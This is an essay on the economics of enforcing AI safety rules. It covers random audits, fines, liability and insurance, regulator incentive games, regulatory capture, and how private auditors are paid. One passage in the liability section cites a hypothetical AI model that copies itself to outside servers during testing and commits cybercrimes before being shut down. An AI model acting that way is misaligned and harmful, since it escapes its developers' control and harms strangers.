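A flexible budget works better than a quota. Suppose the regulator inspects at random each quarter, with a probability just above 20%. The firm faces the same risk every quarter, so it never gains by violating. The regulator makes about 0.8 inspections a year on average, fewer than the quota of one, although in about 18% of years it makes two or more. A finance ministry that insists on the same number of inspections every year gives up much of this advantage.

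Inspectors may also have to divide their time between firms. Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, study an inspector who can visit only one of two firms in each period and wants as few violations as possible over time. Larger fines let the same inspector deter more firms. If a caught firm loses its gain of 10 and pays a fine of 40, a 20% chance of a visit is enough to deter it, so one inspector could cover five firms. With a fine of 5, each firm needs a 67% chance, and the inspector can't deter both firms with fixed probabilities of visiting each.

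### Choosing what to check

An audit of an AI developer can't cover everything. Suppose the rules require 20 safety controls, such as limits on who can copy a model or checks on its answers about dangerous chemicals. An auditor picks 8 at random and notices a broken control 80% of the time when checking it. If the developer has dropped one control, an audit catches it with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. If it stays broken through three audits, each with a new random selection, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%. Making a new random selection each time matters because an auditor who always checked the same 8 controls would never find a problem in the other 12.

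An auditor can deter violations with fewer checks by focusing on the controls that developers gain most from dropping. Suppose that dropping any of 4 expensive controls saves 10, that dropping any of the 16 others saves 2, and that a caught developer loses the saving and pays 40 for each dropped control. If a check detects a dropped control 80% of the time, the auditor has to check each expensive control in 25% of audits and each cheap one in about 6% to remove the expected gain from dropping it. That averages about two checks per audit, compared with five if all 20 controls were checked equally often. *Audit Games* (Blocki et al., 2013) presents a similar model, in which the auditor commits to a random choice of targets and also chooses how severe the punishment is. Punishment also harms the auditor in this model, so the harshest penalty isn't necessarily the best one.

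This calculation assumes that the auditor knows what each control saves the developer. In a fast-changing industry the auditor may be badly wrong, and a developer will concentrate on whichever shortcut the auditor has underestimated. The auditor can reduce this risk at little expense by inspecting some controls at random, including ones that seem unimportant. Employees who report violations also help, since they may know about shortcuts that no auditor has thought of.

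### The fines in force

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

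Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of 20 billion, ignoring the difference between euros and dollars. By skipping a round of safety tests, which breaks the rules in each place, it can release a model a month early and make an extra 200 million. Both figures are invented, but the gain isn't extravagant for a company with monthly sales of well over a billion.

The maximum European fine would be 600 million. If the developer keeps its gain even when caught, a detection probability of 33% is enough to deter it. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, and if this took away the whole gain, 25% would be enough. These detection rates are possible but demanding for a new office, especially since 3% is a ceiling and the actual fine may be much lower.

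The American penalties are too small by a factor of 50 or more. A $1 million fine can't deter a developer that keeps its $200 million gain, even if detection is certain. California would have to prove more than 200 separate violations to take away that gain.

This comparison somewhat understates the deterrent effect of the state laws, which mainly require developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. A fine of $1 million is large compared with the cost of writing a report. If a developer could save $50,000 of staff time by not writing one, a 5% chance of detection would be enough to offset the saving. The fine is a much weaker deterrent when the report itself would be damaging. If a developer expects to lose a $100 million contract by reporting an accident honestly, a $1 million penalty barely reduces its incentive to keep quiet. Bad publicity, lost customers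 and lawsuits may deter it more than the fine.

### How liability makes a firm careful

Liability, the duty to compensate people whom a firm has harmed, does not require inspections. A court orders compensation after an accident, and the firm takes care beforehand because it expects to pay for the harm it causes. Nor does a regulator have to decide which precautions are sensible, which is useful when the firm knows much more about its technology than anyone else.

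Suppose an accident would cause harm of 1,000, and precautions costing 50 would reduce its probability from 10% to 2%. The precautions are worth taking because they prevent expected harm of 80. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. A firm that can pay in full takes the precautions, because its expected cost is 50 + 20 = 70 with them and 100 without them.

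Suppose precautions cost a firm 50 and cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 2%. If the firm has assets of only 500, and an accident would do more harm than that, it can lose at most 500. Its expected cost is 50 without precautions (10% of 500) and 60 with them (50 plus 2% of 500), so it skips them. Lawyers and economists call such a firm judgment-proof, because a court can't make it pay for all the harm. In this example, precautions lower a firm's expected cost only if its assets exceed 625.

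Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews several complications. One is that if a firm goes bankrupt after an accident, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to the victims, so precautions cost a poor firm slightly less than they appear to. This lowers the threshold in the example from 625 to 612.5. Citing the economist Steven Shavell, Trout notes that this effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, so it matters little for rare catastrophes. Trout also describes strong evidence from environmental accidents that firms with few assets do take less care.

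A firm's incentive to take precautions also depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, a firm pays damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the court demands the precautions in the example, a firm that takes them pays 50 and nothing more, so a firm with assets just above 500 will take them. Negligence therefore works on some firms that are too poor for strict liability to influence. But courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does, as Trout notes. If every firm skips a test, skipping it may not count as negligent, and then even rich firms lose the incentive to run it.

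Liability is also more important when an accident harms strangers than when it harms a firm's customers. Customers may stop buying a product that harms them, so the firm has a reason to be careful even without the courts, but strangers don't have this influence. One of Trout's examples is an AI model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anybody shuts it down. The model hasn't been released, so there are no customers to lose, and the victims have no relationship with the developer.

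Trout assessed whether AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, by asking whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but many startups could not. Trout concluded that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main problem and that the race for market share, overconfidence and underinvestment in shared safety research probably mattered more.

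That conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure, which reflects what insurers can pay, not what an accident might cost. If an AI system helped cause a pandemic, the harm could run to trillions of dollars, and even the richest developer would be judgment-proof. Insurers could not cover a shortfall that large either. Trout puts the combined reserves available to American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion.

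### When compulsory insurance helps

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, since it would be paying to cover losses that fall on other people, but a law can require it to. Suppose the firm with assets of 500 must insure against the full harm of 1,000, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is 100 without precautions and 20 with them. Precautions now save the firm 80 and cost it 50, so it takes them, even though its assets are still only 500.

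Insurance encourages precautions only if the insurer can tell a careful firm from a careless one. If it charges every firm 100, a firm that spends 50 on precautions saves nothing. Such a policy can even make a careful firm careless. Without insurance, a firm with assets of 800 would take precautions, because they cost 50 and reduce its expected loss by 64. With full cover at a flat price, it would stop. The insurer's information can be imperfect, as long as the premium reflects at least 62.5% of the true difference in risk.

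The cover also has to be large enough. Suppose the law requires the firm with assets of 500 to insure only the first 100 of harm. Precautions then save the firm 8 in premiums and 40 in its own expected losses, but they cost 50, so the firm skips them. In this example, the firm has reason to take precautions only once the required cover reaches 125, which brings cover and assets together to 625.

A large company may also try to meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary, known as a captive insurer. The premium then stays within the company, and nobody outside it checks the company's precautions.

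Trout uses these considerations to compare two possible laws. The weaker one covers many firms and many small harms, requires about $100 million of cover, and allows captives and broad exclusions. The better one covers only the few most advanced developers and named catastrophic risks. It requires cover of $2 billion or more, bars captives, and accepts only financially strong insurers. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the research.

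Under the better law, insurers might be unwilling to sell the insurance. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer some hundreds of millions of dollars of cover, at a price of 6–10% of the amount insured, but expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. To address this, developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government could make existing insurers share the risk. Trout prefers a mutual because its members would have both the expertise and the incentive to monitor each other.

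The nuclear industry offers a precedent. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations regularly and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a related body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which members of the industry's mutual insurer must belong to. After one company ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the government regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs.

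The 2024 paper recommends copying much of the nuclear liability system. The developer alone would be liable for an AI catastrophe, regardless of fault, up to a cap. Bankruptcy already limits what a firm pays, so a cap well above the firm's assets, with compulsory insurance up to that cap, would make the firm face more of the harm than before. A cap that is too low would weaken the incentive to take care. In the example with harm of 1,000, a cap of 600 would lead even a rich firm to skip precautions, because they would save it only 48, less than they cost.

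The comparison with nuclear power has weaknesses. Government inspectors have also watched nuclear power stations closely, so it is hard to say how much of the stations' safety record is due to insurance. Nuclear power stations change slowly, but AI developers release new models every few months, and insurers have almost no past losses from which to set prices. Trout's 2025 article discusses an objection by the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to price an individual AI company's risk.

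Insurance with a flat premium may discourage activities that aren't worth their risks, even if it can't make firms more careful. Suppose a project would earn 60 before any losses from accidents. The uninsured firm with assets of 500 goes ahead carelessly because it expects to lose only 50, although the project costs society at least 70, including harm. A flat premium of 100 would stop the project, but a premium that is too high will also stop worthwhile ones.

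Insurance can't cover every risk. Insurers cope reasonably well with dangers they have thought of, even when the odds are uncertain, but Trout finds that they failed badly with ones they hadn't, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. A court can't award damages if nobody can trace the harm to a particular developer, and without damages a liability insurer has nothing to pay. For disasters too large for commercial insurers, Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium in advance and spend the money on safety. The premium would act as a tax on risk, and the government would have to estimate that risk itself.

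## What makes a regulator enforce its own rules

The regulator in the inspection game had a reason to do its job because it lost 20 whenever it missed a violation. Other models drop that assumption. Their regulator is an organisation with income and costs, such as a private firm that carries out audits for a government, and it enforces the rules only if doing so is profitable.

### A game with users, developers and regulators

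In each round of the game that Alalawi and colleagues study, one user, one developer and one regulator are matched at random. The user chooses whether to adopt the developer's AI system, the developer chooses whether to comply with the safety rules, and the regulator chooses whether to enforce them. If the user adopts the system, the payoffs are as follows.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
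|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | $b_U$ | $b_P-c_P$ | $b_R-c_R$ |
| Complies | Doesn't enforce | $b_U$ | $b_P-c_P$ | $b_R$ |
| Violates | Enforces | $\varepsilon b_U$ | $b_P-u$ | $b_R-c_R-v$ |
| Violates | Doesn't enforce | $\varepsilon b_U$ | $b_P$ | $b_R$ |

Each b is a benefit from adoption. The regulator's benefit, $b_R$, is its funding, which might come from a tax on AI sales. Safe development costs the developer $c_P$, and enforcement costs the regulator $c_R$. Punishment costs the developer u and the regulator v. A user still gets a fraction ε of the benefit from an unsafe system, and ε is negative if the system does the user more harm than good. If the user doesn't adopt, there are no benefits or punishments, but a complying developer still pays $c_P$ and an enforcing regulator still pays $c_R$.

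Let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of developers who comply and z the share of regulators who enforce. Adopting brings a user $b_U$ with probability y and $\varepsilon b_U$ otherwise. Complying always costs a developer $c_P$, and saves it u if the user adopts and the regulator enforces. Enforcing always costs a regulator $c_R$, and costs it v more if the user adopts and the developer violates. The average gains are therefore

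$$\begin{aligned}
\text{from adopting:}\quad & b_U\,\bigl(y+\varepsilon(1-y)\bigr)\\
\text{from complying:}\quad & uxz-c_P\\
\text{from enforcing:}\quad & -c_R-x(1-y)v
\end{aligned}$$

A regulator always loses by enforcing the rules, and the size of the loss doesn't depend on the fine u, so raising the fine gives the regulator no reason to impose it. As regulators copy colleagues with higher payoffs, enforcement dies out. Compliance then dies out too, because without enforcement it only costs money. Users then adopt unsafe AI if ε is positive and avoid AI altogether if ε is negative.

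In most of their simulations, Alalawi and colleagues set all three benefits at 4, u at 1.5, and $c_P$ and v at 0.5. If the enforcement cost is also 0.5, universal cooperation would give users 4 and developers and regulators 3.5 each. If ε is −0.1, everyone ends up with 0 instead.

This happens because, in the model, the regulator's funding depends on adoption, which no single regulator affects, and because the regulator doesn't care whether anyone gets hurt. The second assumption is unfair to many public officials but reasonable for private audit firms.

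### Paying for catches

One remedy is to pay a regulator a reward r each time it catches a violator whose system a user has adopted. The gain from enforcing becomes

$$-c_R+x(1-y)(r-v).$$

The second term shrinks as more developers comply and is zero when they all do. A regulator that disliked missing violations would have the same problem, because that dislike would enter the formula in the same way as r.

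Suppose r is 2, so that catching a violator earns a regulator 1.5 after the cost of punishing, and suppose every user adopts. If no developer complies, enforcing brings the regulator a net gain of 1. If two thirds of developers comply, the net gain is zero, and if they all comply, the regulator loses 0.5. Regulators therefore stop enforcing once compliance is common, violations return, and enforcement becomes profitable again. Averaged over a full cycle, a third of developers violate the rules and a third of regulators enforce them.

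Doubling the fine on developers to 3 would halve the share of regulators who enforce and leave the violation rate at a third, just as Tsebelis found for heavier penalties in the inspection game. A larger reward for each catch would reduce violations, but no reward would eliminate them. If each catch brought the regulator 5 after costs, the average violation rate would fall to 10%.

Users will tolerate the cycle if unsafe systems aren't too harmful. When a third of developers violate the rules, adoption is worthwhile on average as long as the harm to a user from an unsafe system is less than twice the benefit from a safe one. Even then, adoption can disappear for good if ε is negative and few users adopt at first, because regulators then earn few rewards for catching violations. This happened in several simulations.

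Paying the regulator by results also gives it a financial interest in violations. With these numbers, an enforcing regulator earns 5 when it meets a violator and 3.5 when it meets a compliant developer, so it would lose money by warning developers in advance. Some pay schemes for private auditors try to avoid this by rewarding careful checking instead of violations found.

### Users who look at the regulator first

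Alalawi and colleagues' other remedy is conditional trust. Users see the regulator's reputation before they choose, and they adopt a system only if its regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that doesn't enforce now loses its funding, so the gain from enforcing is

$$-c_R+b_Rx+(r-v)x(1-y).$$

When every developer complies, the last term is zero but $b_Rx$ remains, so the regulator still gains by enforcing if $b_Rx$ is greater than $c_R$. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, this requires more than one user in eight to adopt on these terms. If the fine is also larger than the cost of compliance, universal adoption, compliance and enforcement together form a stable outcome.

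This no longer holds when enforcement is expensive. At a cost of 5, a regulator with funding of 4 loses money by enforcing when all developers comply. Discerning users, who wait for an enforcing regulator, can then be worse off than naive ones. They often get nothing, whereas naive users would get some benefit even from unsafe AI if ε is positive.

Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend building up governments' capacity to test AI and subsidising promising evaluators. Under an American proposal for compulsory testing before release, the government's testing centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An understaffed centre that missed its deadlines would thus let developers release models before it had finished testing them.

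Conditional trust is easier for users than judging AI systems themselves, but it is still demanding, because they have to know which regulator checked which system and whether it tested the system or only did the paperwork. Alalawi and colleagues suggest keeping a public register of AI models and having evaluators publish their planned tests in advance. In their own model, users get this information without effort, and it is always correct.

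Suppose instead that users judge a regulator correctly with probability a. When all developers comply, enforcing raises the regulator's expected funding by $(2a-1)b_R$. For this to cover the cost of enforcing, users need to be right a little over 56% of the time if the cost is 0.5, and 87.5% if it is 3. The higher figure seems a lot to expect of ordinary customers, though perhaps not of a hospital or bank with its own experts.

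A more serious problem is that users may not benefit from checking whether a regulator is lax. Users in this version can choose only between conditional trust and never adopting. If some could also adopt without checking, they would do at least as well as those who check whenever adoption is worthwhile at all, and better if any regulators are lax. This is because developers in the model behave the same way whichever regulator they meet, so a system with a lax regulator is as likely to be safe as any other. Checking would help users if developers cut corners mainly where they knew the regulator was lax, which is plausible but isn't in the model.

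The regulator's funding also has to depend on adoption. An agency with a fixed budget loses no money when users stay away, so users' discernment gives it no reason to enforce its rules. The mechanism doesn't protect third parties either. If an AI system is useful to its customers but helps somebody attack a power grid, the customers have little reason to care who inspected it.

*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulates another game with firms, users and a government that may or may not regulate. When rewards and penalties were both weak, all 64 starting points led to non-cooperation. With a well-chosen balance of the two, governments could end up regulating, firms supplying accurate information and users relying on it.

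### Journalists as watchdogs

Users could learn about regulators from journalists and other commentators, but those people have interests of their own. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add them as a fourth population. A commentator can pay $c_I$ to investigate and then gives a correct recommendation. One who doesn't investigate is wrong with probability $p_w$. A correct recommendation improves the commentator's reputation by $b_I$ and a wrong one damages it by $c_w$. If every user follows the recommendations, investigating pays when

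$$p_w(b_I+c_w)>c_I.$$

With $p_w$ = 0.5 and $c_w$ = 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile if being right brings any reputational benefit. If it costs 5, it is worthwhile only if that benefit is above 9, which is more than twice what a user gains from safe AI.

If commentators investigate developers, users avoid unsafe systems, and a developer that violates the rules loses a sale worth 4, which deters it more than the fine of 1.5. Developers then comply, and regulators don't enforce the rules because they gain nothing by it. Journalism replaces regulation in this case, and could be useful where no regulator exists.

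If commentators investigate regulators, they supply the information that conditional trust needs. All four groups can then cooperate, provided that commentators gain from investigating, enforcement costs regulators less than the funding it brings, and the fine exceeds the cost of compliance. If enforcement costs 5 and brings in funding of 4, cooperation breaks down however well commentators investigate.

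The model assigns the same investigation cost, $c_I$, to regulators and developers, so it doesn't show which are easier to investigate. In practice, regulators probably are, because there are fewer of them and some of their work leaves a public record of decisions and fines, whereas a developer's test results may never be made public. Balabanova and colleagues recommend making institutions, as well as AI systems, more transparent to lower the cost of investigation.

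The model treats $p_w$ as fixed, but it should fall as more developers comply. If every developer complied, a commentator could call every system safe without investigating and never be wrong. If $p_w$ equals the share of developers that violate the rules, with $b_I = 4$, $c_w = 1$ and $c_I = 0.5$, investigating stops being worthwhile once fewer than 10% of developers violate them. Like regulators who are paid for catching violations, commentators have less incentive to investigate as their vigilance improves compliance. Subscribers who pay for thorough reporting regardless of what it finds would help more than readers who pay for scandals.

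### When the firm rewards the regulator

In the models described so far, developers cannot influence the regulator directly. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that this is the normal result of regulation. A rule may be worth a lot to a few firms while costing each customer very little, so the firms organise and lobby but the customers don't. One thing the firms seek is control over the entry of new competitors.

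In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled a different kind of capture, in which a firm pays a regulator to stay silent. A legislature relies on an agency to find out whether a firm has low costs. If the agency reports low costs, the firm loses profits, so the firm is willing to reward the agency for hiding the evidence. To counter this, the legislature can pay the agency more for evidence than the firm would pay for silence, or design the firm's contract so that the firm has less profit to protect.

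The same reasoning can be added to Alalawi's game. Suppose a regulator has found a violation. Reporting it earns a reward of 2, and punishing the developer costs the regulator 0.5, so the net gain is 1.5. If the regulator stays silent, the developer avoids a fine of 1.5. The developer can rarely offer cash, so it offers favours such as a future job, and each unit it spends on them is worth 0.6 to the regulator. Its best offer is therefore worth 0.9, less than the gain from reporting, so the regulator reports. If the fine rises to 10, the best offer is worth 6, and the regulator stays silent unless the reward is above 6.5. A heavier fine was useless in the original game, but here it makes the regulator easier to corrupt unless the reward also rises.

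Albino, Hu and Bar-Yam (2013) find a similar condition for capture in *Corporations and Regulators*, using a general game between a company and its regulator. Capture occurs when the company gains more from it than the regulator loses, and the regulator's loss comes mainly from the risk of legal and social penalties. Their remedies include separating companies from regulators more strictly, giving regulators their own sources of market knowledge and spreading regulatory power widely.

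There is little formal work on regulatory capture in AI. *Both eyes open* (2023), a model of private regulators, discusses capture but does not include it in the mathematics. If being first to market is valuable enough, developers could reward regulators for approval with more than any government offers, and regulation might then be worse than nothing by giving false reassurance. The paper argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than one public body. That might be true, but a developer that can choose its regulator can also look for the most lenient one.

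Firms can capture a regulator without bribing it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would find it hard not to defer to firms that know far more than it does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that detailed rules for a complex industry require detailed knowledge, and that the American government is severely short of AI specialists. It would have to get much of its expertise from the firms, whose advice would reflect their own interests.

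### Would regulation protect the leading firms?

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, along with limits on the pace of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs but startups can't. For example, a compliance cost of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 40% for one with $50 million.

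In Stigler's kind of capture, leading firms want strict rules because the rules keep competitors out, whereas in Laffont and Tirole's kind, the firm wants leniency for itself. Evidence for one kind isn't evidence for the other, and a remedy for lax enforcement could increase the burden on startups.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed exempting smaller developers by requiring tests only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The government could block a release only because of four named kinds of risk, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that compliance should not protect companies from liability and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws. A firm that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would probably ask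 for the opposite. Still, Anthropic might gain from the law whatever its motives. Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

The dispute is then about where to set the threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's objection to an earlier Anthropic draft bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. This criticism of a fixed threshold is fair, because computing gets cheaper and more firms cross the threshold each year. A threshold that rose with the size of the largest models would avoid the problem.

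Exempting smaller firms carries risks, however. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) finds a similar risk in a formal model of competing AI providers. Closer scrutiny of dominant companies makes it easier for new ones to enter the market, but the newcomers can get away with more safety violations, and competition then lowers safety.

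## How to pay private auditors

Private firms find it easier than governments to hire people who know how to test advanced AI models. Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes using this advantage by creating a market in regulation. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Every developer has to hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. This differs from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, decides what counts as safe enough.

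*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes how such a market could reduce the risk that somebody uses an AI model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every developer of the most advanced models needed a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license companies whose tests gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The experts would develop more specific criteria as the science improved, and a company whose tests fell short could lose its licence.

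Because the licence sets a minimum quality, private regulators would compete on price and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark expect this market to attract investment in better tests, which governments are bad at developing. A government might also find it easier to oversee five or ten regulators than a thousand AI companies. Countries would not need to agree on common rules, since each could license the regulators that met its own goals.

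A private regulator could attract customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and say that the system works only if governments are willing to punish lax regulators. They cite as warnings the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the American aviation regulator's underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. The market also needs enough customers, because two or three developers could not support several competing regulators. Clark has worked in the industry that the system would regulate, at OpenAI when the proposal first appeared and later at Anthropic.

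### Bounties and vigilant pay

*Both eyes open* models how a government could pay private regulators, which its 2024 version calls auditors. An auditor first decides whether to be good or poor. A good auditor spends 1 more on staff and tools and catches an unsafe developer with probability 0.6, while a poor one never does. Two developers see which kind of auditor they face and then decide whether to be safe. The government can't tell good auditors from poor ones, so it can't simply pay good ones more.

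The developers run the same kind of race as in Han and colleagues' model, with a prize worth 100 per round, but here detection affects who wins. A caught developer must slow to half the speed of a safe one, so it will probably lose.

In the main example, an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 0.6 probability of a disaster. These values are in the dilemma zone, where competition leaves all developers worse off. A developer's payoffs, leaving out its small market income, are as follows.

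| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor auditor, developer safe** | 49 | −1 |
| **Poor auditor, developer unsafe** | 60 | 30 |
| **Good auditor, developer safe** | 49 | 39 |
| **Good auditor, developer unsafe** | 44 | 25 |

With a poor auditor, a developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. With a good auditor, it does better by being safe. (The published formula for an unsafe developer with a safe rival omits the speed advantage. The 60 and 44 include it, but developers end up behaving the same way without it.)

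The auditor moves first and can predict the later moves, so we can solve the game by backward induction. Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe developer that the auditor catches. A good auditor deters both developers from being unsafe, so it earns no bounty and loses the 1 it spent on quality. The auditor therefore chooses poor quality, which gives it a payoff of 0.

A larger bounty doesn't help, because a good auditor deters developers from being unsafe and so never collects it. It can make things worse by rewarding poor auditors. If poor auditors caught 30% of unsafe developers, which is too few to deter them, a poor auditor would earn 0.36 per developer with a bounty of 1.2 and 3 with a bounty of 10. A good auditor would lose 1 in either case. In Alalawi and colleagues' game, rewards for catching violators revived enforcement from time to time. They fail completely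 here because developers see how good the auditor is before they choose.

Under "vigilant" pay, the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if the auditor missed a violation. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor deters both developers and keeps 0.2 after its extra costs. A poor auditor misses the violations, returns the money and gets 0, so the auditor chooses to be good.

More generally, let $r_h$ and $r_l$ be the profits of a good and a poor auditor before any government payment, and let $p_l$ be the probability that a poor auditor catches an unsafe developer. Good auditing is worthwhile when the payment g satisfies

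$$g > \frac{r_l-r_h}{1-p_l^2}.$$

The probability is squared because an auditor keeps its payment only if it catches both developers. In the example, $r_h$ is −1 and both $r_l$ and $p_l$ are 0, so any payment above 1 is enough. If poor auditors caught 30% of unsafe developers, the payment would have to exceed 1.10.

*Both eyes open* also simulates 50 auditors and 50 developers who copy whoever is doing better. With bounties, auditors became poor and developers stayed unsafe. Vigilant pay made many auditors good, but not all, because developers sometimes drift into being safe whichever auditor they have. A poor auditor then has no violations to miss, so it keeps the full 1.2 while a good one keeps only 0.2. Auditors then stop spending on quality, and unsafe developers return.

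Two further simulations suggest that vigilant pay is fragile. Paying a fifth of the money as bounties was enough to make the scheme fail. Reducing the number of developers from 50 to 10 also weakened it, because small populations behave more erratically. This is a concern for advanced AI, which has few leading developers.

### When auditors give up

In the main example, an auditor that catches about 42% of unsafe developers is enough to make safe behaviour spread. If the auditor could ban a caught developer from the race, about 25% would be enough, but *Both eyes open* doubts that a government could keep a powerful, established company out of the market.

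Better detection can also lead to over-regulation when the risk is low. Across a wide range of risks and speed advantages, a detection probability of about 60% gives the best balance.

The size of the payment involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the technology is safe enough that both developers cut corners even under a good auditor. The auditor then catches both only 36% of the time, so with a payment of 1.2 it loses 0.57 on average and stops trying. With a payment above about 2.8, it would keep auditing and slow down the developers it caught.

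*Both eyes open* compares this system with a government regulator that has the same 60% chance of catching an unsafe developer. The government always inspects thoroughly, so it deters unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma zone, which the auditors don't quite manage. But it also punishes developers when the risk is low. The paper concludes that private auditors are the better choice when a government doesn't know how risky a technology is, because they stop when they can't make a difference.

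This comparison is less convincing than the argument about bounties. It assumes that a public regulator can never learn to relax, although many relax too readily. The comparison also favors auditors because they give up when they can't deter developers. If a disaster has a 20% probability and developers are still 1.5 times as fast without precautions, a good auditor won't deter them, even if most of the harm would fall on the public. When *Both eyes open* adds large harms to outsiders, over-regulation is no longer an important concern, and higher payments to auditors are justified.

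### Who finds out what the auditor missed?

Vigilant pay depends on the government discovering the violations that auditors miss. The model assumes that it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers a missed violation with probability q. A poor auditor that never catches anybody now keeps $(1-q)g$ on average, while a good one still gets $g-1$. Good auditing is then worthwhile only if

$$g > \frac{1}{q}.$$

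If the payment is 1.2 times the extra cost of good auditing, the government has to discover more than 83% of the violations that auditors miss. If it discovers only 20%, the payment has to be more than five times that cost.

Accidents will reveal some missed violations. In the main example, unsafe developers have disasters 60% of the time, so a government that relied on disasters to reveal missed violations could make the scheme work with a payment above 1.67. But if only 1% of violations led to disaster, the payment would have to exceed 100. The government would also get its money back only after the harm had happened.

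Fining auditors as well would reduce the payment needed. If the government discovers 20% of missed violations and pays 1.2, a fine of more than 3.8 for each discovery is enough. However, even good auditors miss violations, and they may leave the business if one mistake could ruin them. *Both eyes open* therefore recommends that governments keep monitoring AI companies directly. This weakens the case for using private auditors to make up for the government's lack of expertise, though checking a sample of the auditors' work takes fewer experts than doing all of it.

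### An experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state's regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors would report more honestly if the factories no longer chose and paid them.

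Under the existing system, a factory paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. An honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. In the two-year experiment, the researchers moved 233 of the 473 factories, chosen at random, to a new system. They assigned auditors to these factories by lot and paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

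The repeat measurements showed that auditors under the old system often understated pollution. For fine particles from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

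The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms.

Factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

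Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. But the pay can't have been the only reason for the improvement, because doing the measurements properly cost an auditor roughly 26,000 rupees more than not doing them, while the least accurate auditors earned only 17,500 less than the most accurate. Some auditors may also have feared losing their licences, and none had to please a factory to get the next job.

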